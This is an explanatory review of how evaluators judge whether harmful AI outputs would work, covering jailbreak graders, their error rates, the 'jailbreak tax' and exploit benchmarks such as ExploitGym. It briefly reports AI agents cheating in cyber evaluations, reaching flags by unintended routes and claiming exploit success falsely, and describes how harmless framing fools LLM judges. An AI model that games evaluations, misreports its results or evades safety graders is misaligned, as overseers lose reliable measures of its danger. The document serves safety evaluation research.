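# Automated oracles for judging whether harmful AI outputs would really work

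## What does it mean for a harmful output to work, and who decides?

AI companies and government institutes test models for danger partly by asking them for dangerous things, such as an exploit for a piece of software, a procedure for making a toxic chemical, or a message meant to manipulate a particular reader. A person or a program then has to decide whether the output would work. Software testers call whatever makes that kind of decision an oracle, or more plainly a checker. Computer security has fairly good oracles, because a machine can often run an exploit and record what happens. Biology and persuasion mostly have none, so graders read the text, grade a simpler task instead, or occasionally run a trial with volunteers.

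Recipes raise the same difficulty without the danger, since one can judge a recipe by reading it or by baking it. Torrico (2025), in *The Potential Use of ChatGPT as a Sensory Evaluator of Chocolate Brownies*, tried the reading method. He gave ChatGPT (version 3.5) the ingredient lists of fifteen hypothetical brownies, asked it to describe each one as if it had tasted it, and then had it score its own description out of ten. Every brownie got between 8.5 and 9.5. One recipe replaced all the sugar with citric acid, the sour substance in lemons, at a fifth of the total weight. It scored 9.5, the same as the standard recipe. Baking and tasting the brownies would have tested ChatGPT's ratings, but nobody did, so the study has no true scores to compare them with. A newer model might score the citric acid version lower.

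### Compliance, correctness and effect

"Did it work?" combines three questions. Compliance is whether the model supplied what the person asked for. Correctness is whether the content is true and the steps would fit together as written. Effect is whether the intended thing would happen if somebody used the output. If someone asks a chatbot for a brownie recipe, compliance means it provides one, correctness means the quantities and temperatures are sound, and effect means that this particular cook, using their own oven, would end up with an edible brownie.

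A yes to one question doesn't guarantee a yes to the next. A chatbot that gave the citric acid recipe when asked for brownies would count as fully compliant, even though the recipe is wrong. Instructions can also fail while containing little that is false. In *How2Everything*, Chang, Lo and colleagues (2026) collected about 351,000 everyday procedures from the web to test how well models write instructions. One of their examples is a model's method for making glazed nuts in a slow cooker. The steps sound reasonable, but they leave out the cooking times and whether the lid should be on or off. The researchers class this as a "critical failure", meaning a flaw that prevents the cook from reaching the goal or makes the instructions unusable.

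Compliance is also hard to judge. Much of the research on it concerns jailbreaks, which are prompts or other manipulations that make a model answer a request its developers trained it to refuse. *How Real is Your Jailbreak?* (2026) describes a model that received a question about physical assault and replied with harmful material about "assault on the internet". Earlier evaluations would have counted that as a successful attack, though the reply answers a different question. *MLCommons Jailbreak Benchmark v1.0* (2026) addresses mixed replies, in which a model discourages the request and then helps anyway. Its graders give separate scores for how far a reply legitimises the harm and how far it enables it, so that a disapproving tone can't cancel out real assistance.

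*Validity-Aware Jailbreak Evaluation for Large Language Models* (Wu, Wadhwa and colleagues, 2026) treats success as a range, from merely failing to refuse to giving an "operational" answer. An answer counts as operational only if it is relevant to the harmful request, factually correct, in a workable order and complete enough to use. This stricter standard matters because so many harmful requests ask for a method. Wu, Wadhwa and colleagues classed 94.7% of a sample of 322 prompts from five jailbreak datasets as requests for a procedure, though this somewhat overstates the share because they had already narrowed 807 prompt-and-answer pairs to those with multi-step answers. Their method compares each step with web sources, but nobody carries the steps out, so even the operational standard measures correctness rather than whether the steps work in practice.

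For some requests, all that matters is whether the model complies. Wu and colleagues cite synthesis routes for weapons of mass destruction and content threatening identifiable people. A model that answers such a request incorrectly has still broken its rules, but a test of correctness would count the answer as a harmless failure. Developers therefore need one measurement to check whether a model reliably refuses harmful requests and another to check whether it is dangerous.

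### The oracle in software testing

*The Oracle Problem in Software Testing*, by Barr, Harman and colleagues, traces the term "test oracle" to 1978 work by the computer scientist William Howden. The software-testing site DevelopSense quotes his 1981 description of an oracle as an "external mechanism which can be used to check test output for correctness". Howden had simple mechanisms in mind: tables, values worked out by hand, simulated results and informal design documents.

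The definition in Barr and colleagues' survey is more exact. An oracle *D* is a function that takes a record *a* of what a tester did to a system and how the system responded, and returns true (acceptable) or false. It may be partial, with no answer at all for some records. They then imagine a second oracle, the ground truth *G*, which always gives the right answer and which, outside trivial cases, nobody can know. Two properties follow:

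- *D* is sound if *D(a)* implies *G(a)*: whatever it passes really is right.
- *D* is complete if *G(a)* implies *D(a)*: it passes everything that is right.

In general, no oracle is both sound and complete. An unsound oracle produces false passes, marking harmful outputs as working when they would not, and an incomplete one produces false fails, marking harmful outputs as failing when they would work. *The Oracle Problem and the Teaching of Software Testing*, an essay by a software testing teacher, calls these errors the "miss" and the "false alarm" and argues that every oracle is liable to both, because no one can specify everything that should be true after a test. For example, a program that adds 2 and 2 and returns 4 would pass the obvious check even if it took ten hours, which would mean something was badly wrong with it.

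The essay's terms "false pass" and "false fail" become confusing when the output is an attack. In ordinary testing, a false pass misses a fault. In danger testing, a pass means the attack works, so a false pass exaggerates the danger and a false fail hides it.

Ran, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *JailbreakEval*, carried the word over to harmful outputs. They write *O(x, y)* = 1 when a reply *y* fulfils the forbidden intent of a request *x* in a harmful way, and 0 otherwise. Since nobody possesses *O*, researchers put some practical evaluator *E* in its place and report an attack success rate:

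attack success rate = (number of requests for which *E* returns 1) ÷ (number of requests tried)

The *E* in that formula, the grader, is easy to forget. A result such as "this attack succeeds 80% of the time" depends on the grader as well as the model and the attack, so a laxer grader raises the number even if the other two stay the same.

### The kinds of check

The usual checks can be roughly ordered by how many of the steps between text and real-world effect each one covers. A check that covers more steps is not necessarily more reliable, because a poorly run trial can be more misleading than a careful reading of the text.

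Refusal detection is the least demanding test. A program searches the reply for phrases such as "I am sorry" and counts the attack as successful if it finds none. Ran and colleagues reviewed nearly 90 jailbreak papers from May 2023 to April 2024 and found this to be the second most common method, at 23.1% of usage, because it takes very few resources. It checks only for the wording of a refusal, so a poem about chocolate would pass as an answer to a request for a brownie recipe. *An Empirical Measurement of Jailbreaking Evaluators* (2026) therefore calls the method a weak proxy for compliance.

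An LLM judge is a large language model that reads and grades another model's output. Torrico's brownie taster was an LLM judge. Such a judge can detect whether a reply is on topic, detailed and plausible, which makes it a decent test of compliance. It can only estimate whether the content is true, using its training or a web search, and Wu and colleagues found that LLM judges passed many answers that other models had deliberately made wrong. Some researchers instead use a classifier, a model trained to label text as harmful or safe, but *An Empirical Measurement of Jailbreaking Evaluators* distinguishes harmful wording from fulfilling the request, since a reply can be abusive without answering the question or give a dangerous answer politely.

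Barr and colleagues describe the human as the final source of judgement when no automatic oracle is adequate, and the best human judge is an expert. A pastry chef would strike out the citric acid at a glance. The reader's experience matters. Gilbert, in *Stirring Up Trouble*, reports a Utah State University survey in which people rated AI-written recipes much like students' recipes for ease of preparation, common ingredients and time required. Stacy Bevan, who teaches dietetics there, warns that AI advice "can look good to an inexperienced eye". In her judgement as a teacher, experienced cooks will catch the errors, though the survey didn't test this. Experts can check correctness as far as their knowledge reaches, but their reading doesn't settle whether the procedure has a flaw nobody has met before, or whether a less skilled person could follow it. Expert reading is also slow and expensive,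 and Ran and colleagues give cost as the reason human grading had slipped to third place.

With a proxy task, testers mark a harmless or simpler task instead of the dangerous output. For the brownie, this might be an exam on baking or a plain sponge. Wu and colleagues mention two examples from AI safety. WMDP is a set of multiple-choice questions on hazardous knowledge, and Jailbreak Tax measures how much less accurate a jailbreak makes a model on harmless problems with known answers, such as mathematics. Proxy tasks give a real right-or-wrong result, but they don't show whether a model that succeeds at the proxy would also succeed at the real task, just as passing an exam on baking doesn't show that someone can bake.

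An execution check runs the output in a test environment and observes the result, which for a recipe means baking it. Michigan Public (2024) describes a 2022 comparison by the food outlet Tasty between a chocolate cake recipe from GPT-3, an early language model, and one by a professional food writer. The AI cake baked fine but lost a blind tasting because it was sweeter and drier. Whether the AI recipe "worked" therefore depends on whether the goal was a cake or a cake as good as a professional's, and someone has to set that goal before the test. An execution check also observes the result only in the test kitchen. A simulation replaces the kitchen with a computer model and adds any errors that model contains.

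Many outputs don't allow even this much. Chang and colleagues distinguish executable procedures, where running the steps determines correctness, from descriptive ones, which a model can only write down. A language model can explain how to replace a kitchen tap, but no program can run the explanation. Chang and colleagues had to use LLM judges even though their procedures were harmless, so the shortage of oracles is a general problem with instructions for the physical world. Secrecy and danger make it worse in biology and chemistry.

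The strongest check is a trial with people or materials. A tester might randomly assign forty beginners to use the AI recipe and forty to use cookbooks, then count the brownies each group makes. This is the only check that observes what people do with an output, including which mistakes they make and which they fix. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026) lists ways such trials go wrong. Members of the comparison group may secretly use AI, the developer may update the model halfway through, or the volunteers may differ from the people the tester is worried about. A trial also can't test tasks that are too dangerous to assign.

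Researchers disagree about how to run uplift studies. The *Principles and Guidelines* call for a strict significance threshold of 0.005 and enough participants to meet it. *Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory* (2025) abandoned formal hypothesis testing after putting volunteers through a test protocol, and instead recommends recording the number and type of mistakes at each stage. With a handful of volunteers, that is probably more informative because it shows where novices get stuck. But it can't support a claim about how large the AI's effect is, which is usually what a company or regulator wants to know.

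### Uplift

These trials try to measure uplift, which is how much more likely a person is to succeed with the AI than with the resources they would otherwise have. Organisations use the term differently, so two of them can both report "low uplift" and mean different things. According to the *Principles and Guidelines*, the research organisation RAND counts any gain in human performance from AI access, while the UK's AI Safety Institute (now the AI Security Institute) ties the term to bad actors carrying out harmful tasks. OpenAI has used it for the improvement of one model version over another, which involves no human.

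Uplift depends on the person and their situation as well as on the text. A flawless brownie recipe gives no uplift to a pastry chef and not much to anyone with a good cookbook, but even a mediocre recipe might give a lot to a beginner without a cookbook, particularly if the chatbot can answer questions when the batter looks wrong. *Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory* therefore argues that testers should first describe the actor, including their motives and resources, and then define uplift for that actor. For a lone, unskilled person, the measure might be whether they can finish the procedure with poor supplies and no new equipment.

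### What rests on these judgements

Developers already make release decisions based on evidence of whether harmful outputs would work, or on the lack of it. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) records that in 2025 several major developers released new systems with additional safeguards because they could not rule out that the models would help novices develop weapons. They did not need to show that a model's answers would work before adding these safeguards. The report attributes part of the remaining uncertainty to the difficulty of conducting uplift studies. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) recommends pairing such studies with practical thresholds for unacceptable risk. The usefulness of these thresholds depends on how reliably evaluators can tell when a model has crossed them.

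If an oracle wrongly judges that a model's harmful outputs wouldn't work, a company can be led to release a dangerous model with weak safeguards. The opposite error can lead it to restrict a model that poses little threat, and the *International AI Safety Report 2026* notes that some of the capabilities open to misuse in biology also serve medical research. Both errors also carry over into public claims about danger. News stories that report an attack success rate seldom describe the grader, so readers can't tell whether anyone tested the outputs in practice.

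## How often are graders that only read the text wrong?

Published error rates for graders that only read an answer range from under 2% to more than 50%. The rate depends on the grader, the answers it reads and whose labels the researchers treat as correct. In nearly every study, those labels come from people who also only read the text. A low error rate therefore mostly means that the grader agrees with human readers, and both could be wrong about whether the instructions in an answer would work.

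### Empty answers that counted as successes

Many early jailbreak papers counted an attack as successful whenever the model didn't refuse. Yong and colleagues, for example, reported a 43% success rate against GPT-4 and printed the opening of an answer that seemed to give bomb-making instructions. Souly, Lu and colleagues (2024) tried to reproduce this result in *A STRONGREJECT for Empty Jailbreaks*, read the full answers, and found them generally vacuous or incoherent.

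Their response was StrongREJECT, a benchmark of 313 forbidden requests in six categories, including violence, disinformation and illegal goods. An LLM judge decides whether the model refused, then rates the answer from 1 to 5 for how specific and how convincing it is. After rescaling both ratings to run from 0 to 1, the score is:

score = (1 − refused) × (specific + convincing) ÷ 2

A refusal sets "refused" to 1 and scores zero. A rambling non-answer also scores near zero, which improves on older methods. But neither rating measures whether the answer is true. The citric acid brownie recipe gives exact quantities, so a judge that rated it convincing would give it full marks.

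To test the StrongREJECT judge, Souly and colleagues hired five labellers through an annotation company to rate 1,361 answers from four models, then compared the median human rating with the scores from nine automatic graders. On a scale from 0 to 1, a search for refusal phrases scored answers 0.484 too high on average. StrongREJECT's judge averaged 0.012 too high, and the trained classifier from HarmBench, another 2024 benchmark, averaged 0.013 too high. OpenAI's moderation tool, which flags harmful language, averaged 0.161 too low.

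These averages make the better graders look more accurate than they are, because the labellers gave most answers in the sample no credit, and worthless answers are easy to grade. StrongREJECT's judge differed from the human rating by 0.077 on average across all answers, but by 0.196 on answers that the labellers gave any credit.

Fluent but invented answers are harder to catch. *"Not Aligned" is Not "Malicious"* (Mei, Liu and colleagues, 2024) describes a model that answered a question about a dangerous mixture with a precise but wrong figure. A refusal-phrase check passed it. The paper's grading system, BABYBLUE, first uses HarmBench's classifier and a second model to decide whether the target model complied. It then checks whether the text is coherent and fits the details in the request. The last stage depends on the subject. BABYBLUE goes beyond reading the text for code, which it runs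 in a test environment. It compares chemical and biological answers with reference answers from human experts where these exist.

Human experts reviewed 200 answers and judged 90 to be genuine successes. The table compares three graders with the experts. Sensitivity is the share of working outputs that a grader passes, and specificity is the share of non-working outputs that it fails.

| Grader | False passes (of 110) | False fails (of 90) | Sensitivity | Specificity |
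|---|---|---|---|---|
| Refusal-phrase check (from AdvBench, a 2023 benchmark) | 55 | 50 | 44% | 50% |
| HarmBench classifier | 40 | 20 | 78% | 64% |
| BABYBLUE | 11 | 22 | 76% | 90% |

The refusal-phrase check misjudged 105 of the 200 answers, slightly worse than tossing a coin. Yet it passed 95 answers, close to the 90 that the experts passed, because its false passes and false fails nearly cancelled out. A reported success rate can therefore look accurate even when the grader is no better than chance at judging individual answers.

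The comparison probably favours BABYBLUE. Half of the 200 answers came from its own set of requests, which Mei and colleagues designed around cases where invented content is hard to detect.

### The jailbreak tax

Souly and colleagues suspected that jailbreaks produced so many poor answers because they damaged the model's abilities. They tried 37 attacks on Dolphin, a model without safety training, and tried the same attacks on GPT-4o with harmless exam questions. In both experiments, the attacks that most often overcame refusals tended to lower the quality of the answers.

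Nikolić, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *The Jailbreak Tax*, measured this loss without a judge. They made models refuse harmless questions with known answers, then jailbroke the models and checked their responses against the answer key. The questions included 1,000 multiple-choice items on biosecurity from WMDP, 1,000 school-level word problems from GSM8K, and harder competition mathematics.

The researchers made the models refuse in three ways. They gave some models a standing instruction not to discuss the subject, and gave others extra training on examples of refusals. For Claude 3.5 Haiku, they reworded the mathematics problems to mention things like weapons or drugs, and the model refused 92.8% of them without any extra training. Because strange wording might itself make a problem harder, they measured the model's baseline on versions about unicorns and magic potions.

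The formula for the loss is:

tax = (baseline accuracy − accuracy after the jailbreak) ÷ baseline accuracy

The accuracy after the jailbreak counts only the problems the model answered. Suppose a model solves 800 of 1,000 problems before refusal training, for a baseline of 80%. Under a jailbreak, it answers 500 and gets 300 right, which is 60%. The tax is (80 − 60) ÷ 80, or 25%. The 500 refusals don't affect the tax, so it measures the quality of the answers separately from how often the attack works. The attacker would still get only 300 correct answers from the 1,000 problems.

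The eight attacks reduced accuracy by very different amounts. Llama 3.1 70B normally solves 93.9% of the GSM8K math problems. Under the worst attack, it solved only about 8% of those it answered, a loss of about 92% of its accuracy. Under the mildest attacks it kept nearly all of its accuracy, so teaching it to refuse had not destroyed its ability. Claude 3.5 Haiku lost at most 26% of its accuracy, even though some attacks got it to answer more than 99% of the time. Neither an attack's success at overcoming refusals nor the difficulty of the problems predicted how much accuracy the model lost.

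The biology and mathematics results aren't on the same scale, because a model guessing among four options would still get about 25% of the biosecurity questions right. Llama 3.1 70B's baseline on those questions was 79.2%, so a jailbreak that reduced it to guessing would produce a tax of only about 68%.

Nikolić and colleagues, who tested only models from 2024, found that larger versions of Llama 3.1 lost about as much accuracy when jailbroken as smaller ones, but newer evidence suggests that more capable models lose less. Zhu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Jailbroken Frontier Models Retain Their Capabilities*, tested 28 jailbreaks on models from Anthropic, their employer, using five sets of harmless biology questions. Haiku 4.5, the weakest model, lost 33.1% of its accuracy on average. Opus 4.6, at its highest reasoning setting, lost 7.7% on average and 2% under the strongest attack. The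 two studies used different attacks, which may explain part of the difference in their results. Most of the 28 jailbreaks disguised the request in a code, which the weaker models often failed to decode.

The loss persists in some cases. Across the models, Zhu and colleagues found an average loss of 21.8% on the questions that needed the most reasoning and 12.0% on those that mainly needed recall. In a preliminary test on an agentic task, the average loss was 40%. Zhu and colleagues still advise developers not to rely on this loss when arguing that a model is safe. That seems right, because an attacker can choose the jailbreak, so the smallest loss matters more than the average.

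Neither study can show whether real harmful answers lose as much. The real loss could be larger, because a multiple-choice answer is a single letter, whereas one wrong step can ruin a long procedure. It could be smaller if the person asks follow-up questions and catches the mistakes. Zhu and colleagues say they assume the loss carries over from harmless biology. To test that assumption, Nikolić and colleagues suggest that developers give researchers access to versions of their models without safety training, for use on harmful tasks with reliable checks, such as those in cybersecurity.

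### Stricter marking

Huang, Wang and colleagues (2025) kept the harmful questions and tried to mark the answers better. Their benchmark, *GuidedBench*, has a separate marking guide for each of 200 questions, listing the items and steps that a useful answer must contain. An LLM judge checks the answer for each point, and the score is the share of points it finds. Some attack methods with claimed success rates above 90% on other benchmarks scored no more than 30.2% on this one.

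Part of the drop comes from a change in what is measured. The older figures are the share of answers that pass, while the 30.2% is an average share of marking points across only two Llama models. An attack that always drew out a third of the necessary content would score 33% on GuidedBench, but could score 100% with a grader that passes any partial answer.

With the guides, scores from three LLMs marking the same answers varied 76% less than under StrongREJECT. But consistent marks can still be wrong, because the judge checks only whether an answer covers a point. Huang and colleagues deliberately did not check for invented content, so a brownie recipe with an oven temperature of 900 degrees would earn the point for giving a temperature.

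*JADES* (Chu, Li and colleagues, 2025) instead has a model split each request into up to five weighted parts. The system discards irrelevant sentences from the reply, matches the rest to the parts, scores each part from 0 to 1 and adds up the weighted scores. In one example, a user asks for bomb-making instructions and the reply lists baking ingredients. The materials (weight 0.35) score 0, the vague assembly steps (weight 0.45) score 0.25, and the missing final part scores 0. The total is 0.1125, which is below the pass mark. A judge forming one overall impression might have passed the reply because of its tidy format.

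JADES agreed with human annotators' pass-or-fail labels on 98.5% of 400 answers, while the rival graders all agreed on less than 89%. JADES's agreement fell to 86.3% when the labels distinguished partial from full success, mainly because it downgraded 41% of the full successes to partial ones. Regrading older attacks with JADES lowered their success rates, from 93% to 69% for one attack on GPT-3.5 Turbo. For every attack tested, at most a quarter of the remaining successes were full ones.

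The ordinary version of JADES can miss factual errors, so Chu and colleagues added an optional fact-checking step. JADES with this step reached 97% accuracy on 200 answers to 50 questions with reference answers from Wikipedia, more than 10% better than without it. This is encouraging for facts anyone can look up, but it is weak evidence of how well the step would check specialist knowledge.

A simpler change is to score actionable detail separately from rule-breaking. *Speak Easy*, a 2025 paper by Chan, Ri and colleagues that Zhu and colleagues cite, scores answers for how actionable and how informative they are. *Did the LLM Answer the Question?* (2026) proposes testing relevance by having a model try to reconstruct the question from the answer alone. This should catch replies that drift off topic, but not the citric acid recipe, which is plainly an answer to a request for brownies.

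### Judge errors measured in 2026

Despite these remedies, recent studies still find large errors in widely used judges. *How Reliable Is Your Jailbreak Judge?* (Gao, 2026) compared graders with majority votes by human labellers on 596 answers from HarmBench. HarmBench's classifier had a sensitivity of 97.4% and a precision (the share of the answers a grader passes that humans also pass) of 83.5%, so it passed more answers than the humans did. Three general-purpose LLM judges had precision between 81% and 94%, but their sensitivity was between 6% and 65%.

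Those differences can greatly change a reported success rate. At these error rates, if humans passed 300 answers, the classifier would pass about 350 and the least sensitive LLM judge about 20. A developer using that judge could conclude that its model was nearly immune to attack.

Gao also added harmless framing to harmful answers without changing the harmful text. This reversed 57% to 100% of the LLM judges' verdicts, depending on the judge and the framing. Two annotators checked 80 of the reversed cases and found the harmful content intact in all of them. Such framing reversed at most 6.7% of the classifier's verdicts.

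*A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) reports the worst results. It collected 6,642 human labels on answers from four open models under five kinds of attack, then tested four judges on a subset with equal numbers of harmful and harmless answers. On average, the judges did only slightly better than chance. They also tended to get the same answers wrong. One judge's accuracy fell to 17% on answers that the other three all got wrong, so taking a vote among judges does little to prevent errors.

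However, the sample was unusually hard to judge. To save money, the researchers labelled only answers that StrongREJECT's judge had already flagged as harmful, which removed most of the obvious refusals. It is unclear how often that judge was wrong, because the paper counts 1,437 harmful and 5,205 harmless answers but reports them as 78% and 22%, which reverses the proportions.

The accuracy of HarmBench's classifier varies widely with the answers it grades. In *A Coin Flip for Safety*, its accuracy was as low as 45% on one model's answers to plain requests. It agreed with the experts on 70% of the answers in the review by Mei and colleagues. In a small study for *CASCADE Against Jailbreaks* (2026), it reached 82%, with a kappa of 0.64. Kappa measures agreement beyond chance, and 1 means perfect agreement. Another judge in that study, ShieldLM, reached 69%, with a kappa of 0.34. A judge's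 accuracy on someone else's benchmark is therefore weak evidence about a paper's own results.

Repeated attempts make false passes much worse. Some attacks try the same request thousands of times and count as successful if the judge flags a single answer. If a judge wrongly passes a fraction *f* of harmless answers, and its errors are independent, the chance of at least one false pass in *N* attempts is:

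1 − (1 − *f*)^*N*

If a grader wrongly passes 1% of harmless answers, it has a 63% chance of passing at least one in a set of 100. *A Coin Flip for Safety* describes a comparison in which the attack with the highest reported success rate had the lowest rate after the researchers corrected for false passes.

Their correction multiplies the reported rate by the judge's precision, so a reported 80% with a precision of 50% becomes 40%. Gao recommends the same correction, alongside reporting both precision and sensitivity. On its own it can mislead, because it removes false passes but does nothing about false fails. For Gao's least sensitive judge, it would lower a figure that was already far too low. A fuller estimate also divides by sensitivity:

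estimated true rate = reported rate × precision ÷ sensitivity

Both of a grader's error rates change with the model and the attack, so researchers need human labels on a sample of answers from their own tests to calculate them.

Even then, the estimate can be no more accurate than the labels. The labellers for *A Coin Flip for Safety* marked whether a model had complied, and they could label an answer harmful even if its instructions wouldn't work. This means the judges did badly at recognising compliance, which should be easier than recognising instructions that work.

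### A judge needs the expertise it grades

A judge can recognise a wrong answer only if it has enough knowledge of the subject or a correct answer for comparison. Nikolić and colleagues call this problem circular, because researchers test whether a model has dangerous expertise by using another model that may lack it. A judge with the same gaps as the model it grades will tend to pass that model's mistakes, and agreement between the two would then look like evidence of correctness. The judge might also fail a correct answer because the method is unfamiliar.

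The benchmarks deal with this mostly by avoiding difficult subjects or by relying on LLMs for knowledge. Souly and colleagues chose requests that a person with internet access could answer well in under an hour. This made the answers easier to grade and safer to publish, but it excluded the specialist knowledge that worries governments most. Huang and colleagues lacked the knowledge to write some of their marking guides, so they reviewed drafts written by LLMs such as GPT-4o. Where BABYBLUE has no expert reference answer, its judge checks each step against its own knowledge. The judge is a version of Llama 3 with 8 billion parameters, which is small even by 2024 standards.

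Safety training can also make a well-informed model refuse to grade harmful text. When Chu and colleagues used GPT-4.1 for most of JADES's steps, it refused so often that its verdicts agreed only weakly with those of GPT-4o. *An Empirical Measurement of Jailbreaking Evaluators* used a model without safety restrictions for this reason, though such a model may still lack the expertise to grade correctly.

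Human experts could provide an independent check, but few studies use them. Among the comparisons above, only the one by Mei and colleagues describes its human reviewers as experts, and it covers 200 answers across several subjects. BABYBLUE, which used reference answers and code execution, agreed with those experts on 83.5% of the answers. This one comparison is too little evidence to estimate how often an LLM judge would be wrong about an advanced biological or chemical procedure.

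## What can a machine verify about exploits and malware?

An exploit is an input or program that uses a flaw in software to do something the software's owner hasn't permitted. A machine can run an exploit against a copy of the target software and record whether the attack succeeds, but the result holds only for the target and conditions the testers chose. Malware, a program written to do harm, is harder to check because the harm also depends on how far the program spreads, how long it goes unnoticed and what its victims do.

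### Why software suits execution checks

A copy of a web browser on a test machine has the same flaws as the browser on somebody's laptop. Biologists rarely have an equivalent, since cells in a dish only resemble a living body. Testers can also restore the software after a failed attempt. *ExploitGym* (Wang, Schiller and colleagues, 2026) puts each target in a sealed-off environment. The AI agent under test, a model that can run commands and use tools over many steps, can request a clean copy at any time.

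A successful attack often leaves a definite trace, such as an altered database record or a connection to an outside machine. Testers can decide in advance which trace counts as success, and a simple program can then check for it without analyzing how the attack worked. LLM judges, by contrast, may lack the expertise needed to grade the attack.

Without such a check, plausible reports of security flaws can overwhelm the people who have to read them. *ULYSSES* (Oke, Kotalwar and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of curl, a widely used file-transfer tool whose maintainers paid outsiders for reports of flaws. About 20% of the submissions were faulty AI-written reports that read well but contained no evidence that the flaws were real, and the maintainers eventually closed the programme. Oke and colleagues also sampled the security notices that GitHub, a code-sharing site, reviewed and published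 in May 2026, and estimate that about half lacked a working demonstration.

The copy is exact only for the software. A real company also has its own settings, other machines on its network and staff who might notice an intruder, and a test includes these only if somebody adds them.

### What four kinds of evidence establish

Testers have used crashes, comparisons with a repaired version, observed effects and captured flags as evidence that an attack works.

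| Evidence | What it establishes | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| A crash | An input makes the program fail | Whether an attacker could gain anything from the failure |
| A difference between unpatched and patched versions | The result depends on something the patch changed | How much harm the attack could do |
| An observed effect | The attack caused a particular change or leak in the test system | Which flaw the attacker used, and any effects nobody looked for |
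| A captured flag | The attacker read a secret that was off limits | Which flaw the attacker used, and what else they could have done |

A crash is the easiest evidence to collect. Automated tools called fuzzers feed a program huge numbers of odd inputs until it crashes. But most crashes fall far short of a working attack. Wang and colleagues gave agents 898 inputs that each triggered a flaw, and the most successful agent turned 157 of them into working attacks through that flaw within two hours. Some of the others may be impossible to exploit.

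Relying on crashes also misses attacks that succeed without visible errors. Liu, Zhao and colleagues (2026) point out in *A Dual-Loop Agent Framework for Automated Vulnerability Reproduction* that a website can leak data while returning a normal-looking page, and that an intruder who gets past a login screen may look like an ordinary user. By Barr and colleagues' definitions for oracles, a crash check is neither sound nor complete.

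Liu and colleagues set three requirements for a convincing demonstration. It must trigger the flaw in the vulnerable version, with the security impact that the public description gives. It must produce evidence that others can observe, such as leaked data or unauthorised access. And it must fail on a patched version, meaning one in which the developers have repaired the flaw. If *E* is the exploit, *P* the vulnerable program and *P′* the patched one, the core of the test is:

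*E* succeeds on *P*, and *E* fails on *P′*

The second half rules out crashes unrelated to the flaw being tested. For example, if a program crashes whenever it opens a very large file, both versions will probably crash.

This comparison requires both the vulnerable and the patched version, but a newly discovered flaw has no patch yet, and those flaws are often the most worrying. Developers also bundle unrelated changes into the same update. An exploit might fail on the new version because of one of those changes, and testers would wrongly conclude that it had used the flaw they were studying. The result also depends on what testers count as success. If they only check that the program crashed, the comparison shows which flaw caused the crash, but not whether the crash is useful to an attacker.

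An effect check looks for the result that an attacker would want. Oke and colleagues built one for attacks on web applications. It covers eight effects:

- reading a protected file
- creating a file without permission
- reading a database
- changing a database
- sending data out
- running commands on the server
- gaining administrator rights
- getting past a login

The checker tests each effect differently. For access to a protected file, it compares what the agent submits with a secret that the researchers planted. For a change to a database, it looks up the record. For administrator rights, it tests whether the agent's login opens a page reserved for administrators.

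The agent never sees the planted secrets and can't connect to the part of the checker that listens for outgoing data, so any data that arrives there must have come from the target. Oke and colleagues separated the agent from the checker because an agent can't reliably judge its own exploit and may claim success when the application has done nothing unusual.

Oke and colleagues tested the system on WebExploitGym, their set of 25 real web applications with publicly known flaws. The agents received the public facts about each flaw, including the affected component and the intended effect, but no demonstration of how to exploit it. They produced verified exploits for 10 of the 25 applications, including four that previously had no working public exploit. The team had chosen flaws that attackers could exploit, so the 15 failures probably reflect the limits of the agents more than the safety of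 the applications.

An effect check detects only the effects on its list. An attack that just knocked a website offline would fit none of the eight categories, even though it would harm the site's owner.

Testers can make the effect check more uniform by using a flag, a random secret planted where the attacker has no right to look. The attacker has to find the flag and submit it. If the flag is too long to guess, a correct submission is very strong evidence that something got past the intended boundary. It is weaker evidence of how that happened, because the agent might have used a different flaw or cheated. In July 2026, the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) reported that it had found cheating in all its cyber evaluations.

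### ExploitGym

ExploitGym, from May 2026, combines a flag with an LLM judge. University researchers designed it, and Anthropic, OpenAI and Google gave feedback, provided model access and helped run some experiments. Its 898 tasks are based on real flaws in widely used software. Of the tasks, 520 involve ordinary programs from 161 projects, 185 involve V8, the part of Chrome that runs JavaScript, and 193 involve the Linux kernel, the core of the operating system.

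For each task, the agent receives the source code, a description of the flaw and an input that triggers it, but not the patch, which would reveal the cause. It then has two hours to turn the flaw into "unauthorized code execution", which means making the target run instructions with privileges the agent shouldn't have. The environment generates a new flag for the task and keeps it where only an agent with those privileges can read it.

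An attempt succeeds only if the agent captures the flag by using the flaw it was given. After a capture, an LLM judge with its own tools checks the full record of the attempt, along with any files the agent made, to determine whether the agent used that flaw. If the agent found an easier way in, or reproduced a known public exploit for a different flaw, the attempt counts as a flag but not as a success.

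Wang and colleagues first ran every task with the standard defences switched off. They then switched the defences on and repeated the tasks each agent had solved. The last column shows how many of those tasks the agent solved again.

| Model | Flags | Successes | Successes as a share of flags | Successes with defences on |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos Preview | 226 | 157 | 69% | 45 |
| GPT-5.5 | 210 | 120 | 57% | 21 |
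| GPT-5.4 | 65 | 54 | 83% | 3 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 36 | 15 | 42% | 0 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 18 | 12 | 67% | 0 |
| GLM-5.1 | 11 | 4 | 36% | 0 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 9 | 7 | 78% | 0 |

Mythos Preview had 31% more successes than GPT-5.5 but only 8% more flags. GPT-5.5 captured 90 of its flags by an unintended route, and Mythos Preview captured 69 that way. In most of these cases that Wang and colleagues examined, the agent found a more useful flaw near the one it was studying and switched to it. Occasionally an agent decided that the original flaw was a dead end and searched the program for a new one.

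Wang and colleagues use successes as their main measure because it keeps the task the same across agents and shows defenders how serious a particular flaw is. Flags seem the better count for estimating danger, because an attacker doesn't care which flaw gets them in, and an agent that finds a second flaw unprompted is, if anything, more alarming than one that uses the first. The exception is an agent that recalls an old public exploit, which would fail against anyone who had updated their software.

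#### How accurate were the judges?

Two of the ExploitGym researchers independently labelled whether the agent had used the intended flaw in 59 attempts that had captured a flag, then settled their disagreements. They couldn't decide on one attempt. In 30 of the other 58, they found that the agent had used the intended flaw. A judge based on GPT-5.5 matched the human labels on all 58. A judge based on Claude Opus 4.6 matched 56, and both its errors were false passes, in which the agent had used a different flaw.

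A judge that determines how an attack captured the flag performs far better than most of the LLM judges that graded jailbreak answers, because its task is much easier. The flag has already established that the attack worked, and the judge can read a complete record of the attempt. A judge of a chemical procedure, by contrast, has to predict what would happen if somebody followed it.

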